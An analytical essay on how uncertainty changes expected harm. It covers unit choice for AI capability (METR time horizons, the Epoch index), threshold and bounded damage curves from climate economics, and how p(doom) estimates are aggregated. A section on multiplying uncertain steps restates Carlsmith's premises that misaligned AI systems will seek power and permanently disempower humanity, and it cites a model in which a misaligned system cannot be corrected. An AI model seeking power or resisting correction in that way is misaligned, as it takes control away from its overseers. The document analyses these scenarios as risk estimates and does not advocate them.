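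Hannart et al. (2009) objected to Roe and Baker's conclusion that climate sensitivity is so unpredictable. They found that narrowing the uncertainty about feedbacks narrows the uncertainty about sensitivity almost in proportion. In the example, if f lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the range of sensitivity shrinks from 2.4–4.0 degrees to 2.7–3.4 degrees, slightly less than half as wide. The average falls to 3.05 degrees, so three quarters of the upward shift disappears.

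### Which changes of unit are harmless

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit only stretches and shifts the scale, so converting an average gives the same result as averaging the converted values, and a convex curve stays convex. Neither is guaranteed when a conversion does more than stretch and shift the scale.

Let q be a quantity, let u = φ(q) be the same quantity on another scale, and let H(u) be the harm. The curvature of harm in the original unit is

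H″(u) φ′(q)² + H′(u) φ″(q).

The first term reflects the curvature of harm on the new scale, and the second reflects the curvature of the conversion. If harm rises with the quantity and the conversion is concave, as a logarithm is, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first.

If harm always rises with a quantity, putting that quantity on a different scale can give the damage curve any rising shape. The simplest choice is to measure the quantity by the harm it causes, which makes the curve a straight line. Whether the curve is convex therefore depends on the scale. Converting the whole forecast and the whole damage function to another scale leaves the expected harm unchanged, but it changes which forecasts have the same average.

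Climate researchers can handle this dependence on scale because they agree on degrees as a unit and can use physics to convert degrees to carbon and feedbacks. Researchers measure AI capability in hours of human work, doublings of those hours, points on an index or the computing power used for training, and they can convert between these measures only with rough fits to past systems.

### Hours of human work

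The unit of hours comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart from a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each AI system on each task several times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

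METR gives GPT-5, for example, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take human experts, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 also does not succeed half the time on every task of that length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest.

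In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The people who set the task lengths had little background on each task, so the times are probably longer than an expert familiar with the work would need. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to score automatically, and AI systems do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

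METR reports its results in hours, but much of its method works in doublings. For example, the geometric mean of 8 and 32 hours is 16, which is one doubling from each, while the ordinary average is 20. Working in doublings is a sensible way to fit the data, but it doesn't show that harm rises by the same amount with each doubling.

### Points on an index

Other researchers combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, in mid-2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of AI model m on benchmark b is

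score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if they share no benchmark.

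Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect whether harm is a convex function of capability, because shifting or stretching the scale preserves convexity.

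The logistic curve is a less innocent choice. Define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty E = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^α/(K^α + E^α),

which predicts exactly the same scores. No benchmark result could tell us whether C or K is the better measure of capability, yet harm proportional to K is convex in C, and harm proportional to C is concave in K. Equal steps on the index are equal because Ho and colleagues chose the simplest curve. School testing has the same difficulty. As *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* explains, an older method due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the modern logistic method can both place pupils of different grades on a consistent scale, but their units differ.

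Epoch AI calls its index linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues likewise found that capability on their scale follows the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

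If each doubling of METR's time horizons added the same number of index points, the two measures would agree about how much AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in the index from April 2024 and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. Some of the difference is noise and some comes from the choice of tests, but such a loose conversion is a weak basis for translating a damage curve from one unit to the other.

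### One forecast in several units

Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the best AI systems' time horizon next year is 16 hours, and the uncertainty, measured in doublings, follows a normal distribution around that estimate. If the standard deviation is s doublings, the mean time horizon is 16 × 2^(0.35s²) hours, which is about 20 hours when s is 1 and 42 hours when s is 2.

| | Spread of 1 doubling | Spread of 2 doublings, same median | Spread of 2 doublings, same average hours |
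|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours | 16 | 16 | 7.8 |
| Average hours | 20.3 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Average doublings above 1 hour | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, the wider spread doubles expected harm if harm is proportional to hours, and leaves it unchanged if harm is proportional to doublings. The last column holds average hours fixed instead, so the wider spread leaves expected harm unchanged if harm is proportional to hours, and lowers it by about the harm from one doubling if harm is proportional to doublings. Two people who both say they have become more uncertain about capability, with no change in their average estimate, could therefore be describing different columns.

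Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is another possible unit of measurement. Ho and colleagues find that capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of training compute when the training method stays the same. Combining their two fits gives a time horizon proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.62, so doubling compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.5. The exponent is uncertain because it comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models and ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across them.

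The next table compares a horizon known to be 16 hours with a gamble between two equally likely horizons. The worse one is 8 hours, and the better one is whatever keeps the average the same in the chosen unit.

| Average held fixed in | Equally likely horizons | Average hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 8 or 32 hours | 20 |
| Hours | 8 or 24 hours | 16 |
| Training compute | 8 or 22 hours | 15 |

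If harm is proportional to hours in all three rows, uncertainty raises expected harm by 25% in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it by about 6% in the third. The claim that uncertainty about AI capability raises expected harm is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the unit in which the average stays fixed.

### Choosing the unit by what causes the harm

A natural response is to measure AI capability by whatever does the damage. Sea wall planners can use metres of sea level, because storm records show how many more floods each extra metre brings.

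If harm from AI depends on how much skilled labour a criminal can replace, hours of labour seem a comparable unit, but METR's horizon measures the length of one coherent task. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task. A criminal who runs many short attacks at once benefits from cheap copies of a system with a short horizon, while one planning a long intrusion, where each step depends on the last, needs a system with a long horizon. No single capability unit suits both cases, because the first depends on the amount of labour and the second on the length of the task.

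Choosing a unit closer to the harm, such as the number of successful cyberattacks, doesn't remove the problem. If every successful attack does the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of attacks, and a wider forecast of that number with the same average leaves expected harm unchanged. But a forecaster who is unsure about capability still has to convert capability into attacks, and the curvature is now in that conversion. In the extreme case, where capability is measured by the harm it causes, every damage function is a straight line and the convexity argument has no content.

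The relevant curvature is therefore that of the whole chain, starting where the uncertainty enters. This suggests using the unit in which forecasting errors average zero, which for AI may be doublings. METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data far better than a straight line, and a forecaster who extends such a trend and is equally likely to be six months early or late makes errors that are symmetric in doublings. If doublings are the right unit, harm proportional to any positive power of hours, even the square root, is convex in that unit. At a median of 16 hours, widening the spread from one doubling to two raises the average square root of hours by 20%. If harm instead rises by the same amount with each doubling, widening the spread leaves average harm unchanged. Determining whether uncertainty raises expected harm therefore requires evidence about how harm grows from one doubling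 to the next.

The symmetry is an assumption. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4 that extends further above the score than below it. At 5 points per doubling, the interval for this existing system spans 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6 in hours.

### Comparisons that survive a change of unit

The chance that capability exceeds a given level doesn't depend on the unit. A horizon above 16 hours is the same event as a horizon more than four doublings above one hour. Medians and other percentiles also convert directly from one unit to the other, because changing the unit keeps every outcome in the same order.

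If harm never falls as capability rises, a forecast that gives at least as high a chance as another of exceeding any given capability level has at least as high an expected harm. Economists call this relation between forecasts *first-order stochastic dominance*. For example, moving the median from 16 hours to 32 with the same spread in doublings raises expected harm whatever the unit. This comparison can't show that uncertainty is bad in itself, because a forecast that dominates a different one also has a higher average in every unit.

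The table gives the chances for the two forecasts with a median of 16 hours.

| Chance that the horizon exceeds | Spread of 1 doubling | Spread of 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 84% | 69% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 25% |
| 160 hours | 0.04% | 5% |

The wider forecast makes a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, roughly a hundred times as likely, and makes 8 hours less likely. Whether it is worse depends on where the harm arises. In general, the change in expected harm between forecasts X and Y is

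E[H(Y)] − E[H(X)] = ∫ [P(Y > t) − P(X > t)] dH(t),

where dH(t) is the harm added as capability passes level t. This formula gives the same answer in every unit, because it uses the amount of harm added between levels and not the curvature of harm. With these two forecasts, the wider one gives more weight to harm added above 16 hours and less to harm added below. It is plainly worse if a harm begins only at some high level, such as 40 hours.

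Even this method needs people to agree on which systems are more capable, and they may not. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Relabelling a scale cannot reverse the order of two systems on it, so the two rankings must measure different things. A forecaster worried about cyberattacks might well prefer the software ranking.

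Forecasting a concrete task avoids the need for a unit or a ranking. A forecaster can estimate how likely it is that some AI system will be able to carry out a specified attack or laboratory procedure by a given date. General scores are an imperfect guide to such questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

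## Harms with thresholds and upper limits

Of two forecasts with a median time horizon of 16 hours, the wider one implies more expected harm if the harm begins only at 40 hours. If the harm begins at 8 hours, the wider forecast implies less, because it gives a 31% chance of staying below that level, compared with 16% for the narrower one. The effect of uncertainty can reverse in this way for any harm that begins at a critical level, and less sharply for a smooth harm that has an upper limit.

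### A harm that begins all at once

Suppose a quantity does no harm up to 10 and causes total loss above that. If total loss counts as 1, the expected harm is the chance that the quantity exceeds 10. This damage function is a step, which is neither concave, because it is flat before the jump, nor convex, because it is flat after it.

If beliefs about the quantity follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the chance of crossing the threshold of 10 is Φ((m − 10)/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

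| Standard deviation | Chance of crossing, average 8 | Chance of crossing, average 10 | Chance of crossing, average 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% | 58% |

Suppose disaster occurs above a threshold of 10, and an optimist's average is 8 while a pessimist's is 12. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3 for both, the optimist's chance of disaster rises from 2% to 25% and the pessimist's falls from 98% to 75%. The added uncertainty should worry the optimist more and the pessimist less, because each now has to give more weight to the outcome they had almost ruled out. As the standard deviation grows without limit, both chances approach 50%.

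The farther away a threshold is, the more uncertainty matters relative to the average. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the average, a small rise in the standard deviation adds z times as much to the chance of crossing it as an equal rise in the average. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018), a paper on drug doses, makes a similar point, that variance matters more than the average in proportion to how far away the threshold is. For the optimist with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is two standard deviations away, so a small rise in the standard deviation counts twice as much as an equal rise in the average. Once the standard deviation reaches 3, the threshold is less than one standard deviation away and the average matters more.

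More uncertainty raises expected harm when the average is below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. This rule holds when a bell curve widens or when a known value becomes uncertain, but not for every mean-preserving spread. If the threshold is 10 and the quantity is equally likely to be 5 or 11, the average is 8 and the chance of crossing is 50%. Replacing 11 with an even chance of 9 or 13 keeps the average at 8 but cuts the chance of crossing to 25%. The chance falls even though the average is below the threshold, because the added uncertainty spreads out only the outcome that was already above it.

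The rule can also fail when beliefs are skewed. For a lognormal distribution with an average of 8, the chance of exceeding 10 rises to 25% at a standard deviation of 6 and then falls, because widening the distribution further while keeping the average fixed moves most of the probability towards zero. For the same reason, a pessimist with lognormal beliefs and an average of 12 puts the chance below 50% once the standard deviation passes 8. In the 2014 climate simulation, where warming averaged 3 degrees, the chance of exceeding 5 degrees rose with every widening. It would have peaked at about 16% at a standard deviation of 4, which is wider than any case in the simulation.

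### Smooth curves that behave like steps

People often know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. The expected harm at any level x is then the chance that the threshold lies below x. This chance rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its graph is S-shaped if one location for the threshold is the most likely and others become less likely with distance from it.

*Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, a 2012 blog post by Pannell Discussions, advises against managing an ecosystem as if it had a sharp threshold when that threshold could be in many places. In the post's example, if the threshold is certain to be at 0.50, stopping a variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range around 0.50, the same action lowers the chance of disaster by only 4 percentage points.

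The reasoning also works in reverse. Any harm that rises from zero to a maximum of 1 has the same graph as beliefs about a hidden threshold. Let S(x) be the harm at x, and let L be a random threshold, independent of the quantity X, that lies below x with probability S(x). Then

E[S(X)] = P(L < X).

The expected harm from a smooth curve therefore equals the chance of crossing a random threshold, even if the harm itself is gradual and has no threshold at all. If L follows a bell curve with average 10 and standard deviation τ, and beliefs about X follow a bell curve as before, the expected harm is

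Φ((m − 10)/√(σ² + τ²)).

The reversal still happens at 10, but doubt has a weaker effect. With τ = 2, increasing σ from 1 to 3 raises the optimist's expected harm from 19% to 29% of the maximum and lowers the pessimist's from 81% to 71%. With τ = 10, the curve is so gradual that the same increase in σ changes each figure by less than half a percentage point.

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, compare S-shaped curves to a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level. Before the contract expires, its value is an S-shaped function of the current price, since the price can still move. The curve steepens toward a step as expiry approaches. A more volatile market generally raises the option's value when the price is well below the set level and lowers it when the price is well above.

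### Doubt and the value of precaution

The value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the chance of crossing the threshold, so, as with emissions cuts, lower expected harm doesn't always mean less reason to act. The table shows this reduction, in percentage points, for a measure that lowers the average by 1 when the threshold is known to be 10.

| Standard deviation | Average lowered from 8 to 7 | Average lowered from 12 to 11 |
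|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A pessimist with a standard deviation of 0.5 is almost sure of disaster, and the measure lowers the chance by only 2.3 percentage points. If the standard deviation rises to 2, the chance of disaster falls from nearly 100% to 84%, but the measure now lowers it by 15 points. The greater uncertainty gives this pessimist more reason to act, even though disaster is less likely. At larger standard deviations, the measure loses value for both people because it hardly changes the odds.

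Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, find a similar rise and fall in precaution when they model a pollutant, such as phosphorus in a lake. Society benefits from polluting, but the harm grows with the square of the pollutant stock. While the stock is above a threshold, the ecosystem adds a further amount of the pollutant in every period. As random shocks to the stock become larger, the best policy may at first become more cautious, but it always becomes less cautious eventually. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can have the same effect.

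These results disagree with earlier studies in which more uncertainty about a reversible threshold always called for more caution. Brozović and Schlenker attribute part of the difference to how those studies model the crossing. If crossing brings a one-off penalty, uncertainty only raises the chance of incurring it. In their model, a large shock can also push a polluted lake back into its better state. They expect that an irreversible threshold would give the manager a stronger reason for caution. The published version, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (Brozović and Schlenker, 2011), suggests that the rise and fall in caution as uncertainty grows may explain why regulators often argue in opposite directions about the same uncertainty.

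### Why a ceiling rules out convexity

A step and an S-shaped curve both have a maximum, and this alone prevents them from being convex everywhere. Let D(x) be a harm that never falls as x rises, isn't constant and never exceeds M, where x can grow without limit. Suppose D were convex. Since D isn't constant, there are two points a < b with D(b) > D(a). Let s be the slope of the line between them:

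s = (D(b) − D(a))/(b − a) > 0.

A convex curve never becomes less steep, so beyond b it must stay on or above the continuation of this line:

D(x) ≥ D(b) + s(x − b).

The right-hand side exceeds M when x is greater than b + (M − D(b))/s, which contradicts the assumption that harm never exceeds M. D therefore can't be convex throughout. ProofWiki's *Differentiable Bounded Convex Real Function is Constant* gives a tangent-line version of this argument for functions defined on the whole number line.

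Taleb conjectures that a smooth response to a dose must have a concave stretch if it starts at zero and levels off at a ceiling. The argument above proves this, since a smooth curve that isn't convex throughout must be concave over some interval. It doesn't show where that interval is or that the curve stays concave afterwards. For example, a harm that climbs to its maximum in several steps has a convex stretch at the start of each step.

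Climate damage has a ceiling if harm means lost output, because an economy can't lose more than everything it produces. Annan's quadratic curve reaches 100% at 18.8 degrees and can't continue. Economists who study high temperatures therefore use curves that approach 100% gradually. The one that Freeman and colleagues use is

D(T) = 1 − exp(−βT²), with β = 0.006585.

Its second derivative is

D″(T) = 2β(1 − 2βT²) exp(−βT²),

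which is positive only while T is below 1/√(2β), or about 8.7 degrees. The loss at that point is 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39% of output. A different β would move the temperature but not the 39%.

Uncertainty about warming raises expected harm below the curve's turning point and lowers it above. Replacing a certain 3 degrees of warming with an even chance of 2 or 4 raises the expected loss from 5.8% to 6.3%. Replacing a certain 12 degrees with an even chance of 9 or 15 lowers it from 61% to 59%.

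The turning point differs between damage curves. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010) compares Nordhaus's curve with a steep one, like Ackerman and Stanton's, on which 12 degrees of warming destroys 99% of consumption. Weitzman describes the steep curve as having something like a tipping point near 6 degrees.

| Damage curve | Stops being convex at | Loss at that point |
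|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's curve | 11.8 degrees | 25% |
| Freeman and colleagues' curve | 8.7 degrees | 39% |
| Weitzman's steep curve | 5.8 degrees | 45% |

Weitzman's steep curve makes high temperatures far more damaging, but it also turns concave at a much lower temperature. Replacing a guaranteed 5 degrees of warming with an even chance of 3 or 7 raises the expected loss from 25% to 38%. Replacing a guaranteed 8 degrees with an even chance of 6 or 10 lowers it from 87% to 73%. On this curve, uncertainty is therefore a strong reason for more concern if one expects moderate warming, but a reason for less concern if one expects extreme warming.

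The harm from human extinction has a ceiling because once nobody is left, a stronger cause can't kill anyone else. If extinction follows whenever some quantity passes a critical level, harm is a step function of that quantity, and the expected harm is the harm of extinction times the probability of passing that level. Counting the loss of all future generations makes the step much higher, but it multiplies the expected harm under every forecast by the same number, so it can't change whether added uncertainty raises or lowers that harm. If someone has bell-shaped beliefs about the quantity and already expects it to pass the critical level, more uncertainty around the same average lowers the expected harm, however bad extinction would be.

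### Ways around the ceiling

One reply is that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, since some people would count permanent suffering on a vast scale as worse. This raises the upper limit on harm, but it doesn't make harm convex, because harm could still be flat between one catastrophe and the next. Suppose passing 10 causes extinction, with a harm of 1, and passing 20 causes something five times as bad. For a pessimist with an average of 12, more uncertainty first lowers expected harm, then raises it as the worse outcome becomes more likely. Expected harm is 0.98 when the standard deviation is 1, 0.76 when it is 3, 0.87 when it is 5 and 1.43 when it is 10.

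Harm might instead have no maximum. In economics this can happen even when output can't fall by more than 100%, because well-being may fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. If risk aversion, γ, is below 1, losing all consumption reduces well-being by a finite amount, so harm still has a maximum. Freeman and colleagues find that in this case the loss of well-being in their model is convex only below 1/√(2β(1 − γ)), which is 12.3 degrees for γ = 0.5. If γ is 1 or more, well-being has no lower limit, and the loss is convex at every temperature. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the loss is exactly βT², the squared rule again.

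If well-being has no lower limit, any positive chance of losing everything makes expected harm infinite, and we cannot tell whether more uncertainty makes it worse. Weitzman, who uses γ = 3, keeps the calculation finite by assuming that warming cannot exceed 18 degrees. With that limit, if greenhouse gases reach 750 parts per million, up from 280 before industrialization, society should be willing to give up 42% of its consumption to avoid all climate change. The figure falls to 9% with a limit of 12 degrees and rises to 62% with a limit of 24 degrees.

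Harm can also be convex all the way to its maximum if x has an upper limit, because the proof requires x to grow without limit. For example, the share of a country's power stations that fail in a storm can't exceed 100%, and the harm could plausibly accelerate up to that point. But a change of unit can also create such a limit. Warming T has no obvious upper limit in degrees, but T/(1 + T) never exceeds 1. The limit helps only if the average stays fixed in the unit that has the limit.

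The argument from convexity needs a convex curve only over the range of outcomes that beliefs cover, and the proof establishes little about how far the curve stays convex. Annan's curve has a loss of 2.6% at 3 degrees and is rising there by 1.7 percentage points per degree. A convex curve with that loss and slope would have to reach 100% by about 60 degrees, so the ceiling alone shows only that the curve must stop being convex by then. For realistic warming, what matters is where the chosen curve stops being convex and how much probability lies beyond that point.

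The table combines two of the damage curves with Weitzman's lognormal distribution for climate sensitivity, which has a median of 3 degrees and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5. It counts only lost output and compares the expected loss with the loss if warming were certain to equal its average.

| Damage curve | Greenhouse gases (parts per million) | Average warming | Loss if warming is certain | Expected loss |
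|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues' | 550 | 3.2 degrees | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Freeman and colleagues' | 1,000 | 5.9 degrees | 20.8% | 21.9% |
| Weitzman's steep curve | 550 | 3.2 degrees | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Weitzman's steep curve | 1,000 | 5.9 degrees | 48.6% | 43.7% |

With Freeman and colleagues' curve, uncertainty raises the expected loss at both 550 and 1,000 parts per million, even though warming at the higher concentration has a 12% chance of exceeding the curve's turning point of 8.7 degrees. The steep curve has a turning point of 5.8 degrees. At 550 parts per million, warming has only a 4% chance of exceeding it, and uncertainty more than doubles the expected loss. At 1,000 parts per million, the chance is 45%, and uncertainty lowers the expected loss by about 5 percentage points.

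## Uncertainty about a probability

Because extinction is all or nothing, expected harm depends only on how likely extinction is. People who debate AI often state that probability directly, as their p(doom), without forecasting capability or misalignment. Many add that they are very unsure of the figure.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause harm L. Expected harm is p × L, which is linear in p, so uncertainty about p doesn't change it as long as the average of p stays the same. If L is 100 and p is 10%, expected harm is 10. If p is instead equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 10%, and expected harm is still 10, the average of 1 and 19.

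The result can fail if the size of the harm varies with its probability. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a harm of 50 in the world where its chance is 1%, and 150 in the world where its chance is 19%. The average size is still 100, but expected harm rises to 14.5. If the larger harm goes with the smaller chance, expected harm falls to 5.5. This hardly matters for extinction, because the harm is much the same however likely it was.

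### How widely estimates of p(doom) differ

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists nine published estimates taken from the website of the campaign group PauseAI. They range from less than 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI takeover. In between are a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) at 0.38%, Elon Musk at 10 to 20%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 to 25%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, Daniel Kokotajlo at 70% and Dan Hendrycks at more than 80%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. The figure may be too low, because forecasters who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive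 their points.

The nine people were not a random sample, and their estimates are not all for the same outcome or period. Some cover this century and others have no date, and some count permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Surveys reach more typical experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Field's own survey had 111 respondents, about a tenth of those invited. They rated the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, but the gap is large. Field finds that the answers cluster around two views,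 AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Reducing such a list to a single figure requires choosing a kind of average. One option is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of nine numbers is the ninth root of their product. The table shows three averages of the nine estimates, using the midpoint where someone gave a range and the limit where someone gave only a limit. Since LeCun said only "less than 0.01%", the second row uses a much smaller figure for him that fits his statement equally well.

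| LeCun's estimate taken as | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.000001% | 39% | 20% | 7% |

The geometric mean falls by more than half because one person's estimate moved from nearly zero to even closer to zero, while the ordinary mean doesn't change. If the nine estimates are equally likely to be right, expected harm depends on their ordinary mean, which gives a p(doom) of 39%.

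### Does disagreement among experts raise the risk?

Lewandowsky and colleagues extend their climate argument to disagreement among experts. They imagine that each expert has a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which gives a chance that warming will exceed 4 degrees. In their example, three experts' distributions give chances of about 8%, 5% and 32%. They then represent the experts' figures with a curve that has an average of 20%, widen it without changing the average, and conclude that greater disagreement makes greater risks more likely.

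| Standard deviation of the experts' figures | Experts below 10% | Experts above 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 4% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 16 points | 34% | 13% | 20% |

The two rows are the narrowest and widest of their curves. With more disagreement, far more experts put the risk above 40%, so the conclusion is literally true. But more also put it below 10%. Someone who trusts all the experts equally should give warming a 20% chance of exceeding 4 degrees in both rows, so the disagreement hasn't made dangerous warming any more likely.

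A test on real data shows that the number of alarming estimates can be misleading. In a 1995 survey by Morgan and Keith, one climate expert gave a very low estimate of climate sensitivity and was very confident in it. Lewandowsky and colleagues replaced other experts, chosen at random, with copies of this one, and found that the likelihood of a risk above the tolerable level rose in most cases. But an expert who is sure that warming will be mild gives almost no chance of extreme warming, so each copy must lower the average chance, even when the paper's measure of danger rises.

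The measure would make sense for a society that had set a maximum tolerable risk, say 40%, and counted any breach as a failure in itself. Harm would then be a step function of the probability. Some people also prefer known odds to unknown odds with the same average, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Either attitude can make disagreement worse than agreement, but it needs a separate argument because it isn't part of expected harm.

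Disagreement about the warming itself does raise expected harm, because damage is convex in warming. If three equally trusted experts are certain of 2, 3 and 4 degrees respectively, expected harm under the squared rule is 9.67, compared with 9 if all three are certain of 3 degrees.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Many estimates of p(doom) come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The best known is in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which considers whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It has six premises:

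1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This will grow until humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

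Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying all six gives the probability of the catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

If each of six steps has a probability of 50%, the product of the probabilities is 1.6%. Now suppose each probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, which keeps its average at 50%. The effect on the product depends on how the six probabilities are related.

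| The six probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known to be 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% or 80%, independently | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 20% or 80%, all together | 13.1% | between 0.006% and 26% | 0.4% |
| Three are 80% whenever the other three are 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the probabilities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so it stays at 1.6%. The median falls because most combinations include several low values. About 11% of the combinations have at least five high values, and these account for almost two thirds of the mean.

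If the probabilities move together, the product is either 0.2⁶ or 0.8⁶. The sixth power is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality uncertainty raises the mean, in this case more than eightfold. The probabilities could move together if the steps share a cause. For example, if alignment turns out to be hard, systems may be both more likely to seek power and harder to stop once they do. When some steps become more likely as others become less likely, as in the last row, uncertainty lowers the mean.

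The geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.4% in all three uncertain cases. It depends only on the average logarithm of each factor, so the relations between factors don't affect it. That is a serious defect in a summary of risk, because the chance of catastrophe is over thirty times as high in the third row as in the fourth.

A forecaster can account for a shared cause and still multiply, as long as each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. In the third row, the first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the high values become more likely, so the second step has a probability of 68%, and the later ones have 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. The product of all six is 13.1%. Someone who enters 50% for every step is ignoring this dependence.

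Some models have more than one route to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner use

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over decision-making, p₃ that it is then misaligned, and p₄ that an initially aligned system can't be corrected when its goals later go wrong. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 18.75%. If each is independently 20% or 80%, the mean is still 18.75%, and the median falls only to 13%. If all four move together, the mean is 31%. In this formula, as in any tree of possible events, the result is a straight-line function of each probability when the others stay fixed. Independent uncertainty about the branches therefore never changes the mean.

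### The claim that uncertainty dissolves AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist, argues in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people worried about AI overestimate the danger because they ignore uncertainty about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that advanced AI already exists. Bates also added a question to separate AI that escapes human control from AI that someone deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 18.7%.

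Bates then drew one answer to each of the six questions at random, so the answers could come from six different people, and multiplied them. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%. (The 1.6% in the table above is an ordinary mean.) About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates concludes that the risk is probably below 3%.

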